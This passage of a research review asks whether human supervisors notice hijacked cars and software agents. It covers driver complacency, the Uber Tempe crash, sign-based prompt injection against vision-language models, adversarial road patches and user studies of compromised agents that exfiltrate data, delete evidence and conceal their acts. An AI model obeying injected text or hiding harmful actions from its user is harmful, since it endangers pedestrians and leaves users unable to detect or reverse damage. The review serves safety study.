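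| 2018–19 (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At the start, the first two groups were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight, the share of their Pilot Assist time they spent on other activities had more than tripled. The 2018–19 group was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning.

The increase is less certain than it looks, because the first two groups hardly used the system. The 24.7% figure comes from about 36 minutes of driving by the whole group. In the 2016–17 group, the overall increase in such activities was not statistically significant, although the increase in activities such as eating and grooming was. The 2018–19 group used Pilot Assist for 26 hours, far more than the others, and its level of distraction was high but barely increased.

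Something other than time with the system must therefore affect how quickly drivers relax. The training may have contributed. Researchers had stressed the system's limits to the first two groups, but with the last group they emphasised its benefits and demonstrated it themselves before letting the drivers take over. That group also drove more, and Volvo had updated the software twice by then, so the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

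Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, first showed a silent visual alert if it sensed no turning force on the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds and eventually slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

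Between the first week and the fourth, silent alerts rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles on Autopilot, while escalated alerts fell from 4.2 to 1.5. In the seconds around a silent alert, drivers spent more time looking away from the road than they had in the first week, and they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after it ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned how long they could do other things before the alerts escalated.

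An alert is only a rough sign of inattention. In about half the silent alerts where the cameras showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but not turning it. The researchers also looked only at the ten seconds before and after each alert, so they don't know how attention changed over whole trips. Still, the drivers became better at satisfying the car's check while paying less attention to the road. Tiredness alone plainly doesn't explain that, and sleep would not have changed it. Approval fatigue in people who supervise software agents is the same kind of habit.

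### The death in Tempe

The Uber crash that Elish discusses happened at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, when a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90, drove itself along a fixed test route. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. She had the same duty to watch as a Level 2 driver, but monitoring was her job, and she had trained for three weeks.

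She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Before setting off that night, she placed her phone low in the centre console, and it streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

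| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian by radar but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 s | Comes out of a bend, 74 metres away, and predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Reclassifies the pedestrian as a bicycle | Still looking down |
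| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and holds back its braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Continues without braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Gives up control as the operator steers | Starts to steer left |
| 0 s | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Has not yet braked |

The NTSB calculated that the car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds. An attentive operator who spotted the pedestrian as the car left the bend would have had 1.9 seconds to start braking hard. If the operator had seen the pedestrian as early as the radar did, she would have had 3.5 seconds. Many ordinary drivers need longer than that when there is no alert, but people who test automated cars tend to react much faster. The NTSB therefore reasonably found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less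 severe.

About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. On the same trip, she missed a failure that came with no alert. If an attacker had hijacked the car at a random moment that night, there would have been about a one in three chance that she was looking down.

The crash is weak evidence about how attention fades during a drive. The operator's 26.5-second look came only about 15 minutes after she reached the public road, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Before the trip began, she had already planned to have the programme on. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning poor monitoring by someone who has come to rely on an automated system. Like Bainbridge, it expects people to monitor a reliable system less well, and it says research consistently finds humans "very poor"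 at monitoring automation. It had also identified inattention and overreliance among the causes of two earlier crashes of Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Nobody appears to have checked video of the operator's earlier shifts, so we don't know how often she had done this before.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 other operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. The operator in the crash had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance a few months earlier.

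Uber had also made the car depend more on her. Until autumn 2017, two people sat in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

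Uber's software delayed emergency braking for one second to avoid stopping for false alarms. During that second the car relied entirely on the operator, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software slowed the car only gently.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Afterward, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. Only the first two changes improve human monitoring, while automatic braking would protect a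 pedestrian even if both people were looking away.

### Tesla drivers who took over in time

The best-known evidence that drivers can stay attentive is a 2019 study by Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They recorded Tesla owners in their own cars on ordinary trips, with Autopilot on for about a third of the distance. They examined moments when drivers took back control and found that the drivers had generally stayed ready to deal with situations Autopilot could not handle. The researchers called this "functional vigilance", meaning enough attention, though not necessarily constant, to cover for the system's actual weaknesses.

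Interviews with Tesla users suggest the same. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Many described switching the system off because they expected it to fail, or because it had steered erratically or braked for no reason. But Nordhoff recruited them largely through online Tesla communities, and 91% were men. They were also describing their own behaviour from memory, which favours failures they anticipated over ones they never noticed.

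Not everyone relaxes with practice. Reagan and colleagues also mention an experiment in which drivers who had used partial automation for six weeks still had a higher mental workload with it than when driving by hand.

These findings conflict less with the IIHS results than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. Fridman and colleagues looked at whether drivers took over when they needed to, while Reagan and colleagues recorded what drivers did with their hands and eyes the rest of the time. A driver who eats a sandwich on an empty motorway may put it down before a difficult junction, and she would count as distracted in the Reagan study but functionally vigilant in the Fridman study. Both IIHS studies used data from the same MIT research programme as Fridman and colleagues, so a difference between research groups is not an obvious explanation.

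An analysis that starts from takeovers also leaves out some failures. If a driver should have taken over but didn't, and nothing bad happened, the recording contains no takeover. Such an analysis could easily have missed the six Volvo drivers who let their car drift into the next lane until it came back by itself.

The samples differed too. Fridman and colleagues studied people who had chosen to buy an early version of Autopilot and let researchers film them using it, and who may have been more interested than most in what the system can do. In the IIHS studies, researchers lent cars to people who mostly had little or no experience with this kind of automation, and watched them for only four weeks. Owners had more time both to learn the system's weaknesses and to become complacent, so their longer exposure could have made them either more or less attentive.

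How often the car fails probably matters most. Early Autopilot regularly needed help, which gave owners practice in taking over and frequent reminders to watch. Fridman and colleagues cautioned that drivers might not stay as vigilant with a more capable system. The nearly flawless Volvo on the test track gave its drivers far less practice. A car that an attacker hijacks once in its lifetime may otherwise be extremely reliable, so its driver may get very little practice.

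Owners also learn to watch for the specific failures they have seen. Nordhoff's interviewees often mentioned switching the system off at turns and intersections, in bad weather, and around objects they did not trust it to handle. This knowledge lets them save their attention for the places where they usually need to intervene. But a hijack could happen on a clear, straight road in good weather, where they have learned that they can look away.

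## Injected instructions in vehicles

An attacker can hijack a car with a written sign only if the car's software reads text in the scene and lets that text influence the driving. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can do both. Researchers have used signs to redirect these models in simulators, in photographs of real streets and in a small robot car, but none of these tests included a human supervisor. Studies that did put people in charge of vehicles under attack used other kinds of attack. Any estimate of how a driver would cope with a malicious sign therefore has to combine results from both groups of studies.

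### How a sign becomes a command

A vision-language model converts a camera image into the same kind of number lists it uses for words, then processes the image together with its written instructions to produce text. In a driving system, that text may be an action such as "stop" or "turn left", which the rest of the software carries out. The words on a sign enter the model as part of the image and, as with words in an email, no firm boundary keeps the model from treating them as instructions.

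DriveLM, one of the systems that Burbano and colleagues attacked in the CHAI study, takes six camera images, three from the front of the car and three from the rear. The software prompts the model with a series of questions about what is around the car, what will happen next and what the car should do. A malicious sign can change the last answer while leaving the earlier ones correct.

A driverless car can't ignore all written text, because some signs are meant to change what it does. A road worker may hold up a board that overrides the usual rules, and Burbano and colleagues note that driverless cars already struggle with these workers. The software can't easily limit itself to instructions from trusted sources, because on a public street there is no fixed list of people to trust.

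### What the CHAI signs did

The researchers set up four tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose the safer of two rooftops, and the attacker put a sign on the less safe one. In the second, DriveLM had to choose an action for a car, such as one waiting at a crossing while people walked in front of it. In the third, a drone searched for a particular police car, and the attacker put lettering on a civilian car. In the fourth, a small robot car had to stop behind another vehicle, and a sign told it to proceed. The robot drove in the corridors of a university building, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

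The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign. For the first three tasks, the results come from images the researchers had not used when designing the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
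| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The signs account for nearly all of GPT-4o's wrong answers. InternVL would be a poor driver even without an attack, because it often made the attacker's preferred choice with no sign present, so the sign raised the rate of that choice by only about 18 percentage points in the driving task.

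These figures are mostly based on answers to individual images, while a real car would make many decisions as it approached a sign. In one test that simulated a whole flight, the drone landed on the safe roof every time when there was no sign, and on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one. Some plainly worded signs failed, and the attacker had considerable advantages in these tests, including knowing the model's instructions and being able to try out signs on the same model beforehand.

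The most worrying result for a human supervisor is that the models could detect a hazard and still follow a sign that directed the vehicle into it. In one street scene, GPT-4o chose to brake because of the pedestrians and other vehicles. When the researchers added a sign, it chose to turn left, although it still identified the people crossing. With the robot car, it identified that moving forward could cause a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. Some cars show the driver what they have detected. In a case like this, the driver could see every pedestrian correctly displayed and feel reassured just before the car turned towards them.

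She might not understand the sign either. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also made DriveLM turn left.

### Newer models and real cars

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024, and more recent results vary widely. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested 20 kinds of written attack on models that plan a robot arm's movements. Over 5,670 trials, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Three simple defences cut these rates by 75% to 100%, although one, masking text, could stop a robot from reading labels it needs.

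GPT-4o's 27% is far below its 82% in the CHAI driving task. The two studies used different tasks and different signs, and the CHAI study used an automated search to find the most effective signs. The robot-arm researchers have not yet tested their defences against such signs. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulated environments, for an attacker who knows neither the model's inner workings nor the user's request. Newer models are therefore not reliably safe, but the low rate for Qwen3-VL suggests that their vulnerability varies widely. None of these models was among the leading ones by the end of 2026.

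In the robot-arm study, the model's written reasoning referred to the planted text in 99.9% of successful attacks. Software that checked this reasoning before the arm moved might catch many of them, but a driver couldn't read such reasoning in time.

Burbano and colleagues say they chose off-the-shelf models because commercial autonomous vehicles and drone controllers allow people to use them. This doesn't show which cars on sale let such a model influence steering or braking. The type of car matters for supervision as well as risk, because the driver of a Level 2 car should be watching when the model makes a mistake, but a driverless taxi may carry only passengers.

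The sign attacks were research demonstrations, and they don't show whether anyone has hijacked a car this way on a public road. Attackers have, however, deceived the navigation systems of real aircraft. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent surge in GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position.

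### What the driver would see, and for how long

A hijacked car would probably turn, change lanes, pull away or fail to brake. Cars do all of these things on every trip, and each is wrong only in certain situations. Pulling away from a crossing, for example, is normal once the last pedestrian has reached the kerb. A failure to brake is especially hard to spot because the car's behaviour doesn't change at first.

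The time available depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose a stationary car pulls away towards a pedestrian. If the gap is d, the car accelerates at a and the driver can brake at b, then the latest moment she can start braking is

t = √(2d / (a × (1 + a/b))).

If the gap is 4 metres, the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and hard braking slows it at 7, she has 1.8 seconds to start braking. The same formula works for a car steering out of its lane if d is the sideways distance to the line, a is the sideways acceleration and b is how hard she can steer back. The table also includes a car that fails to slow for a crossing, where her time is counted from when the car should have begun to brake.

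| Hijacked action | Assumptions | Latest moment to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls away towards a pedestrian | 4 m gap; accelerates at 2 m/s²; driver brakes at 7 m/s² | 1.8 s |
| Steers out of its lane | 0.85 m from the line; moves sideways at 2 m/s²; driver corrects at 4 m/s² | 0.8 s |
| Fails to brake for a crossing | Travelling at 50 km/h; normal braking at 3 m/s²; driver brakes at 7 m/s² | 1.3 s |

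By the earlier estimate, an average driver without an alert takes about 3.3 seconds to respond, so she would be too late in all three cases. At the crossing, she would have enough time only if the pedestrian were about 14 metres away. A driver who was ready to brake might respond in less than a second. That would be fast enough in the first and third cases if she recognised the mistake immediately, which many of the Volvo drivers did not do.

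The steering case looks nearly hopeless on these figures, but crossing the line does no harm if the next lane is empty. In any of the three cases, the driver might also gain time by seeing the sign and becoming suspicious before the car responds to it.

Some hijacks would take much longer. A supervisor might have a minute or more to intervene if a drone were flying to the wrong rooftop or a car were following a false diversion. Her reaction time would hardly matter, but she would need to know where the vehicle was supposed to be going.

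### An attack faster than the driver

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) compared an attack directly with drivers' reaction times. The attack used a road patch that looked like dirt, with a pattern that made a car's lane-centring software misjudge the lane. Unlike the CHAI signs, the patch contained no instruction, but it could still send the car where the attacker wanted by altering what the software perceived.

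The researchers tested the attack on OpenPilot, a lane-centring system used in real cars, in 80 scenarios based on recordings of real driving. It succeeded in more than 97.5% of them, taking about 0.9 seconds on average. The aim was to make the car leave its lane before an average driver could react. According to UC Irvine, the researchers took that reaction time to be 2.5 seconds. In further tests, every attack ended in a collision, even with automatic emergency braking.

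The comparison supports the steering estimate in the table, although an alert driver would react in less than 2.5 seconds. But if a patch can push a car over the line in 0.9 seconds, even a driver as quick as those in the German bend experiment would usually correct the steering only after the car had crossed it.

### Drivers under attack

Several experiments have put people in vehicles under attack, but none used an injected instruction. The closest is Aliebrahimi's (2022) master's thesis, *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*. Twenty people each supervised a simulated Level 2 car on four drives of about four minutes. They knew they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but not that the study was about cyberattacks. Each drive ended with a different attack.

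| Attack | Drivers who noticed | Drivers who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light blinds the driver and the car's sensors | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Car ignores a stop sign with stickers on it | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Instrument panel repeatedly goes blank | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Traffic lights change every two seconds | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The stop sign scenario most resembles the CHAI attacks, because someone had altered an object beside the road and the car then did the wrong thing without an alert. Ten of the 20 drivers stopped. Eight of the other ten had noticed the altered sign but let the car drive on, perhaps because nobody was crossing and they saw little danger. Drivers were more willing to stop when the danger was obvious, but seven of the 20 kept going with a light flashing in their eyes. Unless they stopped, the car would hit a pedestrian about 30 seconds after the flashing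 began.

The figures for noticing are probably too high. After each drive, participants answered a multiple-choice question about what had been unusual, and in the stop-sign drive one of the options was a physical change to the sign. Some could have guessed, or realised only when they read the question. The figures for stopping are more reliable, but they may also be too high. The drives were short and each contained an attack, so by the second or third drive participants had reason to expect trouble.

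A blank instrument panel doesn't steer the car, so continuing to drive may have seemed reasonable. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* tested a similar attack on a real road, with 50 people driving a medium-sized truck. Drivers who had no warning of an attack took an average of 30.3 seconds to react. Those who knew one might happen took 16.1 seconds, and those who also had a simple procedure to follow took 7.5 seconds. All the drivers with a procedure stopped. Knowing what to do helped a great deal, but even the fastest group took several times longer than a dangerous turn would allow. Drivers might have reacted sooner if the truck had swerved.

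In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues exposed 32 young people in a driving simulator to three attacks: a false siren, false warning lights on the dashboard, and finally an experimenter taking control and repeatedly moving the car from the left lane to the right. Seven of the eight drivers who had received neither training nor warnings made large steering movements during the lane changes. This suggests that people resist when a car moves sideways without their consent, at least when they were steering it themselves a moment earlier. The experiment did not measure whether they resisted soon enough to stay in their lane.

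About ten minutes of training raised drivers' odds of pulling over nearly sevenfold. With only eight people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Warnings without training had no clear effect on pulling over. They appeared about five seconds after each attack began, too late for any of the three manoeuvres in the worked example. Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, also found that trained drivers in a simulated automated car looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily than drivers who had received a placebo course.

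### Pilots and drone operators

GPS spoofing resembles an injected instruction in that the system works normally but on information an attacker has supplied. Durieux and colleagues had 30 student pilots fly a simulated light aircraft through three spoofing attacks. One sent them towards the wrong airport, another sent them towards the wrong runway in poor visibility, and the third showed their speed falling to zero. The pilots had seen each flight plan beforehand, so they knew where they were supposed to go.

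The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Those with a commercial licence or an instructor rating averaged 42.0 seconds, and beginners averaged 52.3. All the pilots appeared to assume at first that an instrument had failed, and many then looked for evidence to confirm this. In the first attack, a map on a second screen still showed the aircraft's true position. But across the three attacks, the pilots spent about 71% of their viewing time on the flight instruments and the related navigation figures.

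The simulator had no alarms or air traffic controller, either of which might have helped. A driver's job is also easier in one respect, because she can reject a wrong turn without knowing what caused it. A pilot who mistakes false speed readings for an engine failure may follow the wrong procedure and endanger a sound aircraft.

Drone operators did better in experiments at Duke University. Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, asked people supervising several simulated drones to help detect spoofing by comparing a drone's reported location on the map with its live camera view. In 65% of sessions, operators detected more than 80% of the attacks, but 17% of participants lost at least one drone because of detection mistakes.

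*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues) reports results from 36 participants and 641 of these checks. Participants most often compared road patterns, and their error rate was 15.0% with that method, 19.3% with landmarks and 20.4% with terrain. The average, weighted by how often they used each method, was about 17%, counting both missed attacks and false alarms. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) found no significant difference in accuracy between strategies, so operators apparently didn't need one particular technique.

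These are the best results for human monitoring of a hijacked vehicle, but they depended on a camera that the attacker had not altered and a system that prompted operators to check it. The experiments therefore measure how well people judge a case already flagged as suspicious, and they can't show how many attacks operators would have noticed unprompted.

Time also affected how well people compared locations. In a smaller test, Elfar and colleagues showed people a target location and asked which of two other images they were less likely to confuse with it. A group with enough time tended to choose the image the researchers expected. A group under tight time limits showed no clear preference. Its members said they had mostly picked the upper image because they had no time to inspect the lower one. The driver in the steering example would be under far more pressure, with less than a second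 to compare what her car is doing with the road ahead.

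## Whether users notice that a software agent has been hijacked

Users of software agents usually have more time than a driver to notice a hijack, but they may have much less evidence. A driver can see and feel the car turn, while a user whose email assistant has just sent his invoices to a stranger may see only a summary written by that assistant. Researchers have tested people in roughly this position, and most noticed nothing.

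### Why attackers hide a hijack from the user

Users who discover a hijack can often limit the damage by changing a stolen password, warning colleagues or cutting off the agent's access. If they suspect nothing, harm they could have reversed becomes permanent, and the attacker can use the same method on them again.

The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues tested concealment as well as harm. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful act, and a language model then scored the agent's final reply for signs of it. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful act. The reply passed the concealment test in about 53% of those cases, so 8.5% of all attempts met both conditions. With Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the harmful acts came with a reply that passed.

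So even when a hijack works, the reply often contains something that could alert a careful reader. But a user who just wants a summary is less likely to notice it than a language model that was checking for clues. Some replies also failed for other reasons, such as not misleading the user enough about what the agent had done. An attacker who can test attacks on the same model can also discard those that leave traces and send one that doesn't.

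### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues ran the largest experiment on whether users notice a hijacked agent. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, where 303 participants did ordinary jobs with the help of AI agents that the researchers had compromised. Each participant did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes.

| Task | What the compromised agent did |
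|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Put an odd foreign spelling in a letter |
| Choose the best job candidate | Overrated one candidate |
| Write a medical report | Gave a falsely high depression score |
| Assess an applicant's code | Misjudged its quality |
| Answer a question from the web | Stopped searching and invented its citations |
| Find out how to add a software package | Recommended a malicious package |
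| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Put private health details in the flight booking |
| Review and reply to emails | Sent personal data to an attacker, then deleted the evidence |
| Compare transport options | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

The email task closely resembles the case of the stolen invoices. In most of the other tasks, the agent gave the user a false or distorted result rather than acting without the user's knowledge. In the flight booking, the agent failed to keep two tasks separate, and no malicious instruction was involved. In advance tests with GPT-4o, the model that ran the agents, the manipulations worked 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant would have encountered them.

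The researchers concealed until the end that they were testing how participants responded to attacks, and a short tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on the work. Nearly nine in ten had a degree and about half used AI tools every day, so they were probably better prepared than the average user.

The researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and generously counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. They counted an attack as identified only if the participant could also describe how it worked. That standard is strict, since a user can stop an agent without knowing how someone hijacked it. Neither measure records whether the participant would have stopped the agent.

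The questionnaires may also have inflated the reported rates of noticing. In the one for the cover-letter task, participants were asked whether anything had seemed unusual, then told about the manipulation and asked how serious it was. If the other questionnaires followed the same pattern, participants already had a reason to say yes when asked whether anything had seemed unusual in their second or third task.

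### A depression score that didn't add up

In the medical task, the participant asked an agent to write a report from a patient's answers to the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire with nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. Hidden text in the document made the agent report a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed.

Suppose the patient's answers add up to 7 out of 27, which indicates mild depression, but the report gives a score of 22, which indicates severe depression. Nothing in the report would look wrong to the participant, because it is well written and gives a precise number and a conclusion that follows from it. To discover the error, she would have to open the questionnaire and add up nine small numbers, which takes less than a minute.

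Only 7.3% of participants perceived a risk in this task. When the researchers asked how serious such an attack would be, participants rated it 4.33 out of 5 on average, the highest rating of the nine. They understood that a wrong score could hurt a patient, but few had checked it. Clinicians might do better with real patients, since only 24 of the 303 participants worked in healthcare and nobody's health was at stake.

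Checking was harder in the transport task. If the competitor's real fare was $27, the agent showed $37, and users had no document to check it against. They would have had to look up the fare themselves, which was the work they had given to the agent.

### What three kinds of warning achieved

Li and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three warnings. One group saw a disclaimer at the start of the session, and another saw a small reminder beside every reply from the agent. An alert interrupted the third group when the agent produced something suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. The table shows how many perceived a risk, with separate figures for people with advanced technical or coding expertise (the researchers' "domain professionals").

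| Warning | Everyone | Domain professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Only 2.7% of the people shown the disclaimer correctly identified the attack. With the interrupting alert, the figure seems to be 17.2%, although the paper in one place describes both numbers as rates of perception. Only 24% of the people shown the disclaimer noticed it, so that group's result approximates what happens with no warning.

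The result for the alert is more discouraging, because the alert interrupted people at the right moment and warned them that something might be wrong, yet three-quarters of them still reported nothing unusual. In the earlier example, where 5% of attacks hijack an agent, a user who misses 91.4% of hijacks would let about 4.6% of all attacks succeed. With the alert, about 3.8% would succeed, even if the user stopped every hijack she noticed.

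These percentages are approximate because the paper reports its group sizes inconsistently. The description of the experiment gives 101, 103 and 99 people for the three groups, but the table of results lists 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% matches the sizes in the table. A different table shows that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, perceived an attack. That would make sense if the lower percentages are shares of individual tasks and the 28% is the share of people who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. On any of these readings, most hijacks went unnoticed, but the difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance.

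The alert helped most when the user could check the result quickly. In the cover-letter task, where the odd spelling was visible on the page, the share of users who perceived a risk rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. In the web-search task, it rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the transport-fare task, and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task, where the agent had deleted the evidence.

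People who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack often trusted AI agents more afterwards. Several said the warnings made the system feel safer. Users who take a warning as proof of good engineering may become less careful.

### Expertise and suspicion

The domain professionals did slightly worse than other users under every warning. In the task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals perceived a risk, compared with 8.1% of the others. In the code assessment task, the figures were 9.1% and 13.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of an agent's output and assume the process behind it is sound.

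The evidence for a real disadvantage is weak. If the group sizes in the results table are right, the disclaimer group included 69 professionals, and the gap between 6.8% and 9.6% amounts to two people. The evidence on education is better, since participants with a master's degree or doctorate perceived fewer attacks (4.6%) than those with less education (10.7%). The study does show fairly well that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

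Before the tasks, 76% of participants said that they often checked the output of AI systems, but they were no better at noticing attacks than the others. Participants who doubted the agent's output during a task were more than three times as likely to perceive an attack as those who trusted it (23% against 7%). However, the researchers asked about this trust after the task, and someone who had noticed something odd would naturally report trusting the agent less. The difference therefore doesn't show that telling users to be suspicious would triple the rate at which they notice attacks.

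### People are misled by the same pages

A user can't be expected to stop an agent from doing something she would have done herself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, gave people and agents the same misleading web pages. They took 39 tasks, such as checking a flight booking, from 19 real websites and made six altered versions of each page, 234 in all. Each of 39 people did six tasks, using an invented identity that the researchers told them to treat as their own and protect.

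One alteration, which the researchers call a fine-print injection, was a privacy policy shown before the task. It contained an instruction to hand over unrelated personal details, with an official-sounding reason. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy, which means little by itself because almost everyone accepts privacy policies without reading them. But 35 of the 39 (90%) also entered information that the task didn't require. The six agents did so in 18% to 74% of cases, so people did worse than every agent.

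People and agents had some different weaknesses. When a page used emotional language to sell a paid membership, about two-thirds of people signed up, while the agents almost never did. When a membership was already selected as the page opened, the agents kept it 74% to 100% of the time. For people, the paper gives a rate of 36% in the text but 77% in the table. A person could often correct an agent's mistake here if the lower figure is right, but usually couldn't if the higher one is.

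These people were doing the tasks themselves, not supervising an agent. The details they gave away were fictional, which may have made them careless despite their instructions. The result is therefore indirect evidence about monitoring. It suggests that a supervisor who watched an agent fill in an unnecessary field would often see nothing wrong, though she might judge someone else's work more carefully.

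### Watching an agent at work

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested supervision directly. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Participants could pause the recording, let it play to approve the agent's actions, or skip it to reject them.

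The researchers report that supervised agents did better than people alone in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows that they did better in only ten, tied in four and did worse in two. These results still look like good news for human monitoring.

However, Operator itself may account for much of this result. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In the 11 tasks it could handle alone, supervised runs avoided the dark pattern at least 91% of the time. The supervisor's contribution is clearer in the other five tasks.

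| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Supervisors avoided these dark patterns a little over half the time on average. They did better than people working alone in four of the five tasks, but not well enough to serve as a backstop. Each figure comes from about a dozen people, so one person's result changes it by eight to ten percentage points.

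The supervisors often stopped a task at the first sign of unexpected behaviour, for example when Operator didn't scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them from some dark patterns that they never identified. A user could stop a hijack in the same way, without suspecting an attacker, as long as the agent did something that looked odd. In the injection competition, though, the harmful act was always close to the agent's real task, so a user would have less unexpected behaviour to notice.

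Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones". Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone, a difference small enough to be chance. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight people described switching between the two and sometimes missing an action as a result. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice because the display gave no reasons.

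### Programmers who were sure the code was right

In both of these studies, someone had designed the page to mislead. Users also miss mistakes that nobody has tried to disguise, even when checking the work is part of their job. Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and in the other two had a silent defect that passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

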